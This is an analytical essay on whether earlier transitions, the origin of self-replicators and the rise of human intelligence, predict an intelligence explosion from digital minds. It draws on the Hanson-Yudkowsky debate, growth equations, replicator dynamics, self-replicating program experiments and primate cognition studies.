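# Whether past transitions in replication and intelligence predict an intelligence explosion from digital minds

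## The argument from earlier transitions and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a fairly rapid rise from human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond human ability, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Nobody has seen one, and one way to judge how likely it is would be to look at the past. Change on Earth sped up after the first molecules that made copies of themselves, again after the rise of human intelligence, and again with farming and industry. Each of these was a transition, meaning a change after which some quantity, such as population, output or capability, grows at a much faster rate than before. Some writers infer that minds made of software would bring another. The inference has four steps:

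1. Earlier transitions raised the rate of change.
2. They have some regularity in common.
3. Human-level minds made of software would be a transition of the same kind.
4. So the rate of change would rise again.

Few people dispute that growth has sped up in the past, but a "regularity" in those speedups can mean two different things. It can mean a pattern in the numbers. The economist Robin Hanson, debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), counts perhaps four occasions when a faster kind of growth appeared: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these statistics he projects that the next economy will double every week to month. "Regularity" can also mean a pattern in the causes, for example that each time something new began to search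 for improvements and searched faster than whatever came before. A causal pattern like this indicates the direction of change but not a growth rate, so someone could accept it and still think Hanson's doubling time is worthless.

### How the argument developed

The idea of an intelligence explosion began with an argument about machine design, not with precedents. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine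 in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats Good's mechanism as the core of the subject and spells out its steps. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Each step could take a week or forty years, so Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" as a separate idea that may or may not accompany Good's argument.

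Precedents are most useful for filling that gap. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared machine intelligence with the rise of humans. Vinge wrote that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can only try things out in the world. Humans can run "what if" cases in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals. He presented this only as the best analogy he could see. He gave no growth rate, but said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

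*The Intelligence Explosion*, a 2011 abstract by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates how long humanity has needed, at different times, to increase its output enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By their estimate, this took about a million years a few hundred thousand years ago and two centuries by 5000 BC, after farming began. In 2011, it took the world economy ninety minutes.

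They also gave a mechanism in which fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture. Better techniques then supported more people, living closer together. More people had more ideas, the ideas spread more easily, and some people could specialise.

Salamon and Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion does not depend on analogies with evolution or earlier technology, and they say that past speed-ups do not show that AI will work on a faster timescale than technology does now. The precedents support a weaker conclusion, that the years or decades a technology takes to improve today do not guarantee similarly slow progress after digital intelligence arrives. This removes one reason for expecting slow change.

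More recent writers state the forecast with more confidence. The abstract of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, says that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

### Three ways for growth to speed up

The time needed to add a million subsistence livings fell from a million years to ninety minutes, a factor of nearly six billion. The growth rate rose by less than that, because the time an economy needs to add a fixed amount also depends on its size. An economy that grows at a constant 3% a year will add its next million subsistence livings twice as fast once it has doubled, without any transition.

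Doubling times are a better measure, and a simple equation shows what they can do:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the amount of whatever is growing, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly the present amount feeds back into further growth. When A doubles, growth becomes 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling has twice as much to add. So each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes ten years:

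| Growth exponent | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/2 | 10 years | 14.1 | 20 | 28.3 | 72.4 |
| r = 1 | 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| r = 2 | 10 years | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 18.75 |

With r at 1/2, four times the amount gives only twice the speed, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at 1, growth is exponential. Yudkowsky illustrates this case with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to how far he has already pushed it. With r at 2, doubling the amount quadruples the speed, as might happen if a research field had twice as many workers and each was also twice as productive.

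That last case is hyperbolic growth. Its infinitely many doublings take 20 years in total, so a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 20 after 19 years, 200 after 19.9 years, and infinity at 20. No real quantity does this, because energy, materials, time to carry out experiments, or something else runs out first. The equation with r above 1 can therefore describe growth during part of history, but not how that growth ends.

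All three rows of the table would produce a falling series like Salamon and Bostrom's. Even at r = 1/2, a larger economy adds a fixed amount of output sooner than a smaller one, though its doublings keep getting longer. To tell the rows apart, one also needs the levels of output, and even then two explanations remain possible. Growth may have stayed exponential within each period while k jumped between periods, which is roughly Hanson's view of economic history, or r may have been above 1 for a long time.

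The difference affects what a further transition would look like. David Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, describes it as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. This most naturally means that doubling times would shrink. A single jump in k, followed by steady growth at the new pace, would still count as a transition, possibly a very large one.

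### What a digital mind is

A digital mind is software that can do the intellectual work of a human, whether or not it is conscious. Engineers could create one through brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and simulating it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. They could also design or train an AI system that does not copy a particular brain. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that both routes were feasible, but Hanson expected emulations to come first and Yudkowsky expected designed AI.

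Either kind of digital mind would differ from a brain in ways that affect growth, most obviously because it could be copied. Creating the first one would take a great deal of research, but running another copy would take only more hardware. Salamon and Bostrom expect the population to grow until one more mind would earn less than its computation costs.

Software also has no fixed speed. A program that thinks as fast as a person on one machine will think faster on a faster machine, and if software turns out to be the hard part of AI, the fast machines may already exist by the time somebody has written it. Yudkowsky compares neurons that fire perhaps a hundred times a second with processors that take two billion steps in the same time. But a faster clock may not be enough for a better mind. Good expected computers to be about a million times faster than the brain and still thought that an ultraintelligent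 machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of operations running at once.

By Yudkowsky's figures, the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in size over about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Its ability might not grow in proportion, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power might make improvement only ten times faster.

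Finally, programmers can edit software and test the result, which nobody can do to a living brain with any precision. Designed systems should be easier to edit than emulations, since a copied brain would be as hard to understand as the original. If digital minds do the editing, Good's loop of AI improving AI begins.

These differences complicate the third step of the argument, that digital minds would be a transition "of the same kind", because it is unclear which earlier transition is meant. Copying recalls the first replicators, faster thinking recalls Vinge's comparison with natural selection, and a growing population of workers looks more like farming. A precedent could be a good guide to one of these properties but useless for the others.

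### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

The early weeks of the 2008 debate were mainly about whether precedents are any guide at all. Hanson argued that people reason about new things using abstractions, which keep some details and drop others, and that the only question is which abstraction suits the purpose. For example, calculating how hard a hammer hits requires its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil, while seeing that it is dangerous to hold up in a thunderstorm requires knowing that it is long and conducts electricity. Whether two things are alike therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Hanson claimed that humans, farming, industry and machine minds are alike in the respects that matter to growth, and he trusted the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades. He wrote that new theories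 are far too easy to invent, so a theory should be shown to work on something near before it is applied to something distant.

Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart's team as a near case. In the 1960s Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team that built computer tools partly in order to build better computer tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, far ahead of everyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small group with a self-improving toolkit does not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky found the comparison with self-improving AI "flabbergasting". The case is at best a partial test, because Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, whereas in an intelligence explosion the designer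 itself improves.

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Hanson assumed his conclusion by using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, which already implies that they will behave alike. We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have died of it, or because we know how the poison affects the junction between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of prediction for AI, because it can cover a case that nobody has yet observed.

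His best illustration was Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips. It had held for decades by 2008, and he accepted extending the trend to 2015, but not past the arrival of superintelligence. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, he saw no reason for the old pace to continue and thought progress should speed up. He declined to say by how much, because he thought reasoning from causes could support a prediction of faster progress but not a specific figure, such as a doubling time falling by half.

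Both methods have a weakness, and each man came close to admitting his own. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only concepts that could be tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that some observers might well not have had enough to go on. That concession is awkward for his rule about testing theories on nearby cases, because the rule has to handle this sort of event. Yudkowsky wondered what had happened in past clashes between a trend and a causal argument, and found it hard to think of a single case, so his method had no track record either. Hanson was also less confident in his own series than the tone of the debate suggests. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would *not* continue roughly as before.

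### When a regularity carries over

Yudkowsky asked what caused the transitions in Hanson's series, what made one resemble another, and whether the cause still operates today. These questions are compatible with Hanson's own standard, that a concept from growth economics is most useful when it captures how growth happens in many different places. Together, the questions and the standard give a test of whether a regularity carries over to digital minds, which it does only if the mechanism that produced it still operates.

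Salamon and Bostrom describe a mechanism in which more people have more ideas, and the ideas allow still more people. Additional digital minds could presumably have additional ideas, so that half of the loop may still hold. The other half depended on food, births and childhoods lasting well over a decade, none of which limits the number of copies of a program. The general expectation that more minds bring more progress therefore passes the test, but any growth rate that depended on how quickly humans can raise children fails it.

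If a regularity no longer holds, it cannot be used to predict whether digital minds will bring fast or slow change. Its failure is not evidence that change will be slow, because the old mechanism may have been replaced by a faster one or by one that stalls.

The test is also hard to meet, because often nobody knows the mechanism. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series on Bostrom's later book, there is no good idea of what was special about the two periods in which economic growth changed pace, and none of the many proposed causes of the industrial revolution is uncontroversial. So a pattern in the dates and growth rates can be unusable here even if it fits the data well.

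Hanson might object that this concedes the argument to Yudkowsky, since it puts causes ahead of trends. To some extent it does. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critical essay, argues that this is unavoidable. Nobody would use the history of economic eras to estimate whether a single bomb could wipe out humanity, and the essay suggests that the only way to know whether the trend is relevant is to think first about how bombs work. Still, Hanson's warning that theories are easy to invent applies to mechanisms too. A causal story invented for AI alone has not been tested. We need evidence that the mechanism sped things up in the earlier case before we ask whether it would work for digital minds.

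## What the first self-replicators changed

The origin of life is the oldest of the precedents and has the clearest causal story. "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky's essay from his debate with Hanson, describes the universe before anything in it could copy itself. How often a pattern turned up depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Stars are common partly because they last a long time, but how long or brightly a star burned had no effect on what the next star was like. Stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools of organic chemicals more likely, but no process went back to a pattern that had worked and produced variations on it.

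### How copying with errors becomes a search

Suppose that a useful molecule needs one particular arrangement of 40 positions, with two possible units at each. There are about 1.1 trillion arrangements, so chemistry that assembles molecules at random needs about a trillion attempts to find the right one. A molecule that copies itself imperfectly can get there by a different route:

1. It makes copies, so a pattern that already works becomes more common.
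2. Some copies contain an error. These are new patterns, but they differ only slightly from one that works.
3. Most errors do harm or make no difference. Occasionally an error makes a molecule copy faster or last longer, and the new version spreads.
4. Most later errors then occur in copies of the improved version, so the next trials start from there.

Cumulative search takes far fewer trials than blind search because it keeps partial improvements. If each correct unit makes a molecule copy a little better, and each trial changes one position at random, getting from 40 wrong units to 40 right ones takes about 170 trials on average.

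How much selection speeds up the search depends heavily on whether each change improves copying. If ten units must all change before the molecule copies any better, selection cannot favour the first nine changes, and all ten have to occur by chance.

Yudkowsky thought the number of copies mattered much less than the errors in them. He imagined a first replicator with a one in 10^30 chance of forming, which then made ten billion copies of itself. Someone examining random objects would then be ten billion times as likely to find a copy. But a single mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all those copies, and that weight led to nothing further. Hanson accepted this history, adding only that life more likely than not began before the Earth did.

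Copying with errors is still not enough for evolution to continue if no small change leads to a better replicator. The biologists Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argue that life depends on replicators with "unlimited heredity", which can exist in an indefinitely large number of forms. An early computer experiment by Walter Fontana, described in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), shows what can happen without it. Simple programs took one another as input and produced new programs as output. One program returned whatever it received, so when it met a copy of itself it produced another copy. It often took over the whole population, and then nothing new evolved.

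### How replicators compete

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith modelled replicators with the same growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r. In their model, A is the concentration of one kind of molecule, and r depends on how the molecules affect one another's copying.

If the growth rate of a population of molecules is proportional to its concentration raised to the power r, growth is exponential (r = 1) when each molecule copies independently of the rest. Growth is parabolic (r = 1/2) when molecules interfere with their own copying. A strand of something like RNA serves as a template, and the new strand sticks to it. Neither can serve as a template again until they separate, and free strands also pair up when they meet. Because pairing takes two strands, the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of free strands, so once most strands are paired, the number free to copy is proportional only to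 the square root of the total. Growth is hyperbolic (r = 2) when a molecule needs help from another of its kind to copy, because the rate at which they meet rises with the square of their concentration.

The exponent also decides who wins. Suppose that an improved molecule, with k = 2, appears as a single copy among 100 older ones with k = 1. Growth per copy is kA^(r−1), which gives:

| Growth law | New type, growth per copy | Old type, growth per copy | Outcome |
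|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic (r = 1/2) | 2 | 0.1 | Both survive, with the new type ending up four times as common |
| Exponential (r = 1) | 2 | 1 | The new type displaces the old |
| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | 2 | 100 | The old type wins because it is already common |

Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give the usual names for these outcomes: "survival of everybody", "survival of the fittest" and "survival of the common". Hyperbolic growth increases numbers fastest but is the worst at letting improvements spread, because a new mutant always starts out rare. In the example, the new molecule would have to be more than a hundred times as good as the old one to increase its share of the population. Of the three laws, only exponential growth lets a slightly better newcomer replace the existing replicator.

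The first replicators probably did not multiply exponentially. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith expected the first template molecules to multiply more slowly because copies tend to stay paired with their templates, which blocks further copying. Karev and Koonin report that almost all artificial replicators studied in the laboratory show parabolic growth, which is slower than exponential. If early molecules did the same, copying began before natural selection could strongly favor some replicators over others.

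A recent model makes the coexistence of replicator types look less secure. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) point out that in the simple parabolic equation, growth per copy rises without limit as a type becomes rare, so no type can die out. When they tracked free and paired strands separately, some types did go extinct. They also found that a type whose free strands never pair can grow exponentially and invade the community. It then accounts for any further increase in the total concentration of replicators, even if it copies more slowly than the others, and chance fluctuations can eventually eliminate its competitors.

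Selection could also have started with compartments. *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* describes how selection can act on whole compartments, each holding a mixture of replicators, even when it cannot separate the molecules inside them. In either case, Yudkowsky describes a single decisive molecule where there may have been several steps. Copying came first, and effective selection may have needed something more.

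### The limit set by copying errors

Errors supply the variations that selection works on, but too many of them destroy what it has found. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out where the limit lies. Let u be the chance of an error at each position, L the number of positions, and s the factor by which the best sequence copies faster than its mutants. A copy contains no errors with probability (1 − u)^L, so the best sequence produces accurate copies of itself s(1 − u)^L times as fast as the mutants reproduce. If that number falls below 1, the best sequence disappears, even though it is still the fastest copier. For small error rates, this means that selection can maintain a sequence only up to a length of about

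L = ln(s)/u

With 1% errors per position and a tenfold copying advantage, the limit is 2.3/0.01, or about 230 positions. At 100 positions, 37% of copies are perfect and the best sequence easily stays ahead. At 300, only 5% are perfect, too few for a tenfold advantage to make up for the loss. Raising the advantage to a hundredfold only doubles the limit to about 460 positions, whereas cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to 2,300.

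Early life therefore faced a problem known as Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs molecular machinery, but the instructions for that machinery are probably too long for an inaccurate copier to preserve. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith thought that parabolic growth helped, because many different short replicators could coexist when no single long one could survive. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, also report that the error limit is less strict for RNA-like replicators that grow parabolically. So parabolic growth, which weakened selection, may also have preserved enough information for selection to act on later.

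### Self-replicating programs from random code

Researchers can't rerun the origin of life, but they can fill a computer with random programs and see whether any start copying themselves. Many earlier experiments skipped this stage. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how Ray wrote a self-replicating program by hand for his Tierra system and let its descendants evolve, whereas Koza found self-replicators among Lisp programs by random search.

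Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, started without a replicator. Their "soup" usually held 131,072 programs, each starting as 64 random bytes, in a language with ten instructions. In every round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and split it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. The researchers gave the programs no goal or reward.

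In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. A few runs changed almost immediately, and most of the others had not changed by the end. When a takeover came, it was abrupt. The team labelled every byte at the start to trace where copies came from. The number of distinct labels fell gradually from about 8 million to about 3 million and stayed there in soups without a takeover, but it collapsed during a takeover as a handful of labels spread through the soup. Exponential growth in a closed space produces this pattern, since seventeen doublings turn one program into 131,072.

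A first replicator did not always take over. When the researchers planted a working one in a random soup, it or its descendants took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. In one run they traced in detail, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, but a different family of replicators eventually took over.

Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself after billions of executions. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none. Replicators spread quickly in both languages once the researchers inserted one, so the difficulty was in producing the first.

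The 2024 paper attributed the first replicators more to programs modifying one another than to random mutation. Replicators still took over about as often in soups with no random mutation. If this explanation is right, something more efficient than blind chance was already at work before copying began.

Later work by two of the same researchers has undercut that interpretation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a replicator directly, without waiting for it to spread. They could then count how many programs each method had to examine before finding one:

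| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful extra byte added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was about six times better at finding replicators than sampling completely random bytes, but much worse than random sampling from a better mix of bytes. People chose that mix knowing which bytes were instructions, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Even so, the result removes most of the reason to think interaction is especially powerful for finding replicators. Replicators still need interaction to spread through the soup. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from assembling copied fragments into longer ones, replicators kept appearing but no longer took over.

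This fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well. Chance can produce the first replicator, more or less easily depending on the ingredients, and the sudden change comes afterwards. But the sudden change in these soups is in the number of copies, which is different from a sudden rise in what the copies can do.

### Fast copying, slow improvement

A molecule that doubled once a day with unlimited material would have about 10^30 descendants after a hundred days, so early replicators would have run into limits on space and material almost immediately on a geological timescale. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and it filled every habitat it could reach for nearly three billion years before animal brains, the first transition in Hanson's series, appeared about 600 million years ago.

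One of Yudkowsky's own thought experiments helps explain the gap. He imagines replacing several tons of the first primitive replicators with a few modern cells and perhaps a tiny roundworm. The mass of life falls but returns after a few doublings, while its evolution has jumped ahead by billions of years. Nearly all of that time went into finding designs worth copying, since the copying itself was quick.

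Life also did not become steadily more complex. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no evidence that they generally do. They suggested that the increases that did occur may have come from a few major changes in how living things store and transmit information, such as the genetic code and, much later, language. Bacteria have kept copying themselves successfully throughout without becoming anything like animals.

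Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* takes a more optimistic view of the same list. It argues that such transitions now come more often because each one produces better learners, which are more likely to bring about the next, and it counts AI as probably another. But it acknowledges that the first three of the eight transitions on the 1995 list are speculative, and farming, cities and industry are its own additions. The mechanism is plausible for language and writing, but it is harder to see how it applies to the billions of years before anything had a nervous system.

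The artificial soups show a similar mixture of progress and stagnation. On a grid of programs for the Z80, a real computer chip, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw several generations of replicators, and later ones displaced earlier ones by using a more efficient copying instruction. With the related 8080 chip, the replicators always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated, and more elaborate ones never appeared. Even on the Z80, the programs got better at copying, which was the only thing the soup rewarded.

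### What would limit copied software

Software escapes the error limit almost completely because computers can check a copy against the original and correct it. This keeps u close to zero, so a program can be as long as its hardware allows. But perfect copying also removes the errors that gave early life its variation. A million identical copies of a digital mind would be what Yudkowsky called raw material. They could do a great deal of work, but their design would not improve until somebody, possibly the copies themselves, began to change it.

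For this reason, the first replicators are a poor precedent for the easy copying of digital minds, even though copying is the obvious resemblance. They are a better precedent for AI that improves AI, which would change the method of search itself. Yudkowsky used them this way, writing that he would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, and only to judge how large an event it might be.

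Some of what slowed evolution would not slow the engineering of digital minds. Natural selection cannot favour a change that is harmful now but would become useful ten changes later, whereas an engineer can alter ten parts together if there is a theoretical reason why the combination should work. Engineers can also combine improvements from unrelated projects. Both abilities would shorten the search for improvements considerably, but only to the extent that the engineers understand what they are changing.

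Other limits on replicators have close equivalents for digital minds. Copies of a digital mind need chips and electricity, as replicators needed raw materials, so their numbers would also stop doubling at some point. A better program can lose to a more common one, much as a better replicator can under hyperbolic growth. Hanson mentions network effects, where people prefer the product that others already use, whatever its quality.

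Testing may be the most serious constraint. In evolution, the test was survival, which selected for whatever left more descendants. Digital minds that competed only to be copied would presumably get better at being copied, as the Z80 programs did, but not necessarily at research. Making them more capable requires measuring capability, which can require long experiments. If it takes a month to learn whether a change has helped, copying the program in a minute does not shorten the month, although it does make it possible to test many changes at once.

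## What the rise of human intelligence changed

The rise of human intelligence, the precedent that Vinge relied on, let one lineage of apes try out ideas without waiting for natural selection. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, or about seven million according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The main dates since then, with rough brain volumes, are:

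| Event | Years ago | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6–7 million | 400 cm³, if it resembled a chimpanzee |
| *Homo erectus* appears | 1.8 million | 900 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 | 1,350 cm³ |
| Farming begins | 10,000 | about the same |
| Writing begins | 5,000 | about the same |

A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has about 86 billion neurons, compared with perhaps 28 billion. Size alone does not explain the dramatic effects of human intelligence. Alexander points out that the number of neurons rose by about the same factor between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees without any such effects.

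Rapid growth also came oddly late. *Homo sapiens* spent about 97% of its history without farming and 98% without writing. Brains reached their modern size long before anyone could have noticed growth in population or technology within a lifetime. The growth may have come from better brains or from something those brains were slowly accumulating.

### What Yudkowsky infers from the fossils

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives much of the credit to better brains. He wants to know how much ability a mind gains when it spends its ability on improving itself. If every further improvement costs ten times as much as the last, self-improvement soon fizzles out. He thinks the record of the hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, counts against this:

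1. Natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, by mutation and recombination without foresight.
2. Under this steady pressure hominids kept getting smarter, and later gains did not take longer than earlier ones.
3. So the returns to better cognition did not fall off steeply on the way to humans, and there is no known reason why they should start to do so just above the human level.
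4. An AI that improves itself replaces the steady outside pressure with one that grows as the AI gets smarter, so it should climb the same slope faster and faster.

The second step requires fossil evidence that ability rose at least as fast in later periods as in earlier ones. In Yudkowsky's illustrative dates, *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, came 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which came 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. If a comparable improvement had become ten times harder by the second interval, that interval would have lasted 32 million years.

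But fossils don't show how intelligent an animal was, so it is hard to know whether the two improvements were comparable. Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving when he points to changes in throats, tools and campfires, and to a chart of brain sizes that looks either straight or slightly upward-curving. The volumes in the table fit this chart, growing by about 100 cm³ per million years before *Homo erectus* and 300 cm³ after it, but growth then stopped. Yudkowsky accepts that recent evolution did not strongly favour larger brains as such, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

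His argument from energy is better because it does not require a measure of intelligence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour using less energy, and brains would shrink as they became more efficient. Hominid brains grew instead, so improvements in their organisation must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The argument shows that the returns to intelligence were substantial, but not how large they were. It also measures those returns in surviving offspring, which may exaggerate them. If hominids preferred mates who were slightly cleverer than the rest, a small difference in thinking could have led to many more offspring for reasons unrelated to solving problems.

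The argument also needs selection on brains to have stayed roughly constant. If it became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, a steady rise in ability could conceal steeply falling returns. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did intensify, since hominids increasingly competed with their brains, but he sees a limit to how much this can hide. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do it. In a population of 500,000:

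| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Time to spread | At 25 years per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 generations | 22,000 years |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 generations | 219,000 years |

If the benefit of each improvement had fallen very far, evolution would have almost stopped. The time mutations take to spread also limits how much new anatomy could have evolved. Seven million years is about 280,000 generations, enough for a chain of only 320 mutations if each gave a 3% advantage and became useful only after the one before had spread to everyone. Many unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, but complicated new organs need long chains. A human brain looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, which is consistent with this limit.

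Yudkowsky also argues that humans' lack of rivals in intelligence is evidence against steeply falling returns. If returns fell steeply, the leading species would slow down and others would nearly catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, would have reached simple strings of words while hominids were slowly progressing from there to full grammar. Millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over the "poison niche", but humans have taken over the niche for intelligence.

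Even if all of this is right about evolution, engineers may not face the same difficulties. Yudkowsky expects them to have an easier time at every stage because they can plan ahead, as they did with the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has almost never produced. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution spent much more time on the first part. But he acknowledges that engineers might find the early stages far easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier. An AI's position on evolution's path can also be hard to define, since chess programs beat every human without passing through anything like *Homo erectus*.

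### The cultural account

The rival explanation attributes most of human success to what people learn from one another. Its best-known defender, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argues that each generation inherits tools, techniques and habits that no individual could have invented, and adds a little to them. Yudkowsky recognized that this creates a problem for his own view, because humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. Whatever share of the Moon landing we credit to numbers, speech and writing, we cannot also credit to improved neural circuits.

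The cultural account can explain a sudden change without a sudden change in brains. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the chain of learners breaks, on average, at the tenth attempt. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses this point, taken from experiments by Lewis and Laland, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful. Copying errors limited early replicators in a similar way.

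A reader of Ngo's essay objected that some skills are harder to copy than others, as building a house is harder to copy than catching a fish. As learners improve, each skill may go abruptly from easily lost to reliably kept, but the number of skills reliably kept could still rise gradually. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought accurate copying probably matters more when some skills depend on others.

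Isolated populations offer a natural test, since their members have ordinary human brains but few people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had unusually simple tools and lacked the bone tools their ancestors had made. Henrich argued in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills, because most learners fall a little short of their teacher and only a large group reliably includes someone who surpasses the teacher. Critics reply that some of the tools may have stopped being worth making.

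That objection is less plausible for the Inuit of far north-western Greenland, who lost the kayak and the bow after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the people who knew how to make them. Migrants from Baffin Island retaught them these skills about forty years later. Their ability to get food fell and recovered while their brains stayed the same. This is good evidence that culture is necessary, but it does not show that better brains were unimportant, because no group of chimpanzees has ever had technology like the kayak.

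### Comparing children with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the cultural account against the idea that humans are more intelligent in general. If larger brains made every kind of thinking better, young children should beat apes at everything. If humans evolved mainly to learn from one another, then at some age children should be no better than apes at understanding objects but already much better at understanding people.

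The team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not read and had not been to school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities, and using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture, and working out what someone had tried and failed to do.

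On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both answered about 68% of trials correctly, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. Within the physical tasks, children were better at judging causes before acting, while chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using a stick.

The result supports the cultural account, with some reservations. The experimenters were human, which could have made the social tasks easier for the children, although all the apes had grown up in close contact with people. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with much more mature animals. Adult humans would have done far better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues attribute adult skills largely to years of learning from others, but testing children at two and a half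 cannot separate the effects of that learning from those of the further growth of a large brain.

The tasks may also have been too easy to reveal differences in general intelligence. Other researchers have since given some or all of these tests to many more species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports similar performance in monkeys and apes, and the raven study found that ravens do about as well as great apes. If animals with such different brains get similar scores, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that their brains are equally good at physical reasoning.

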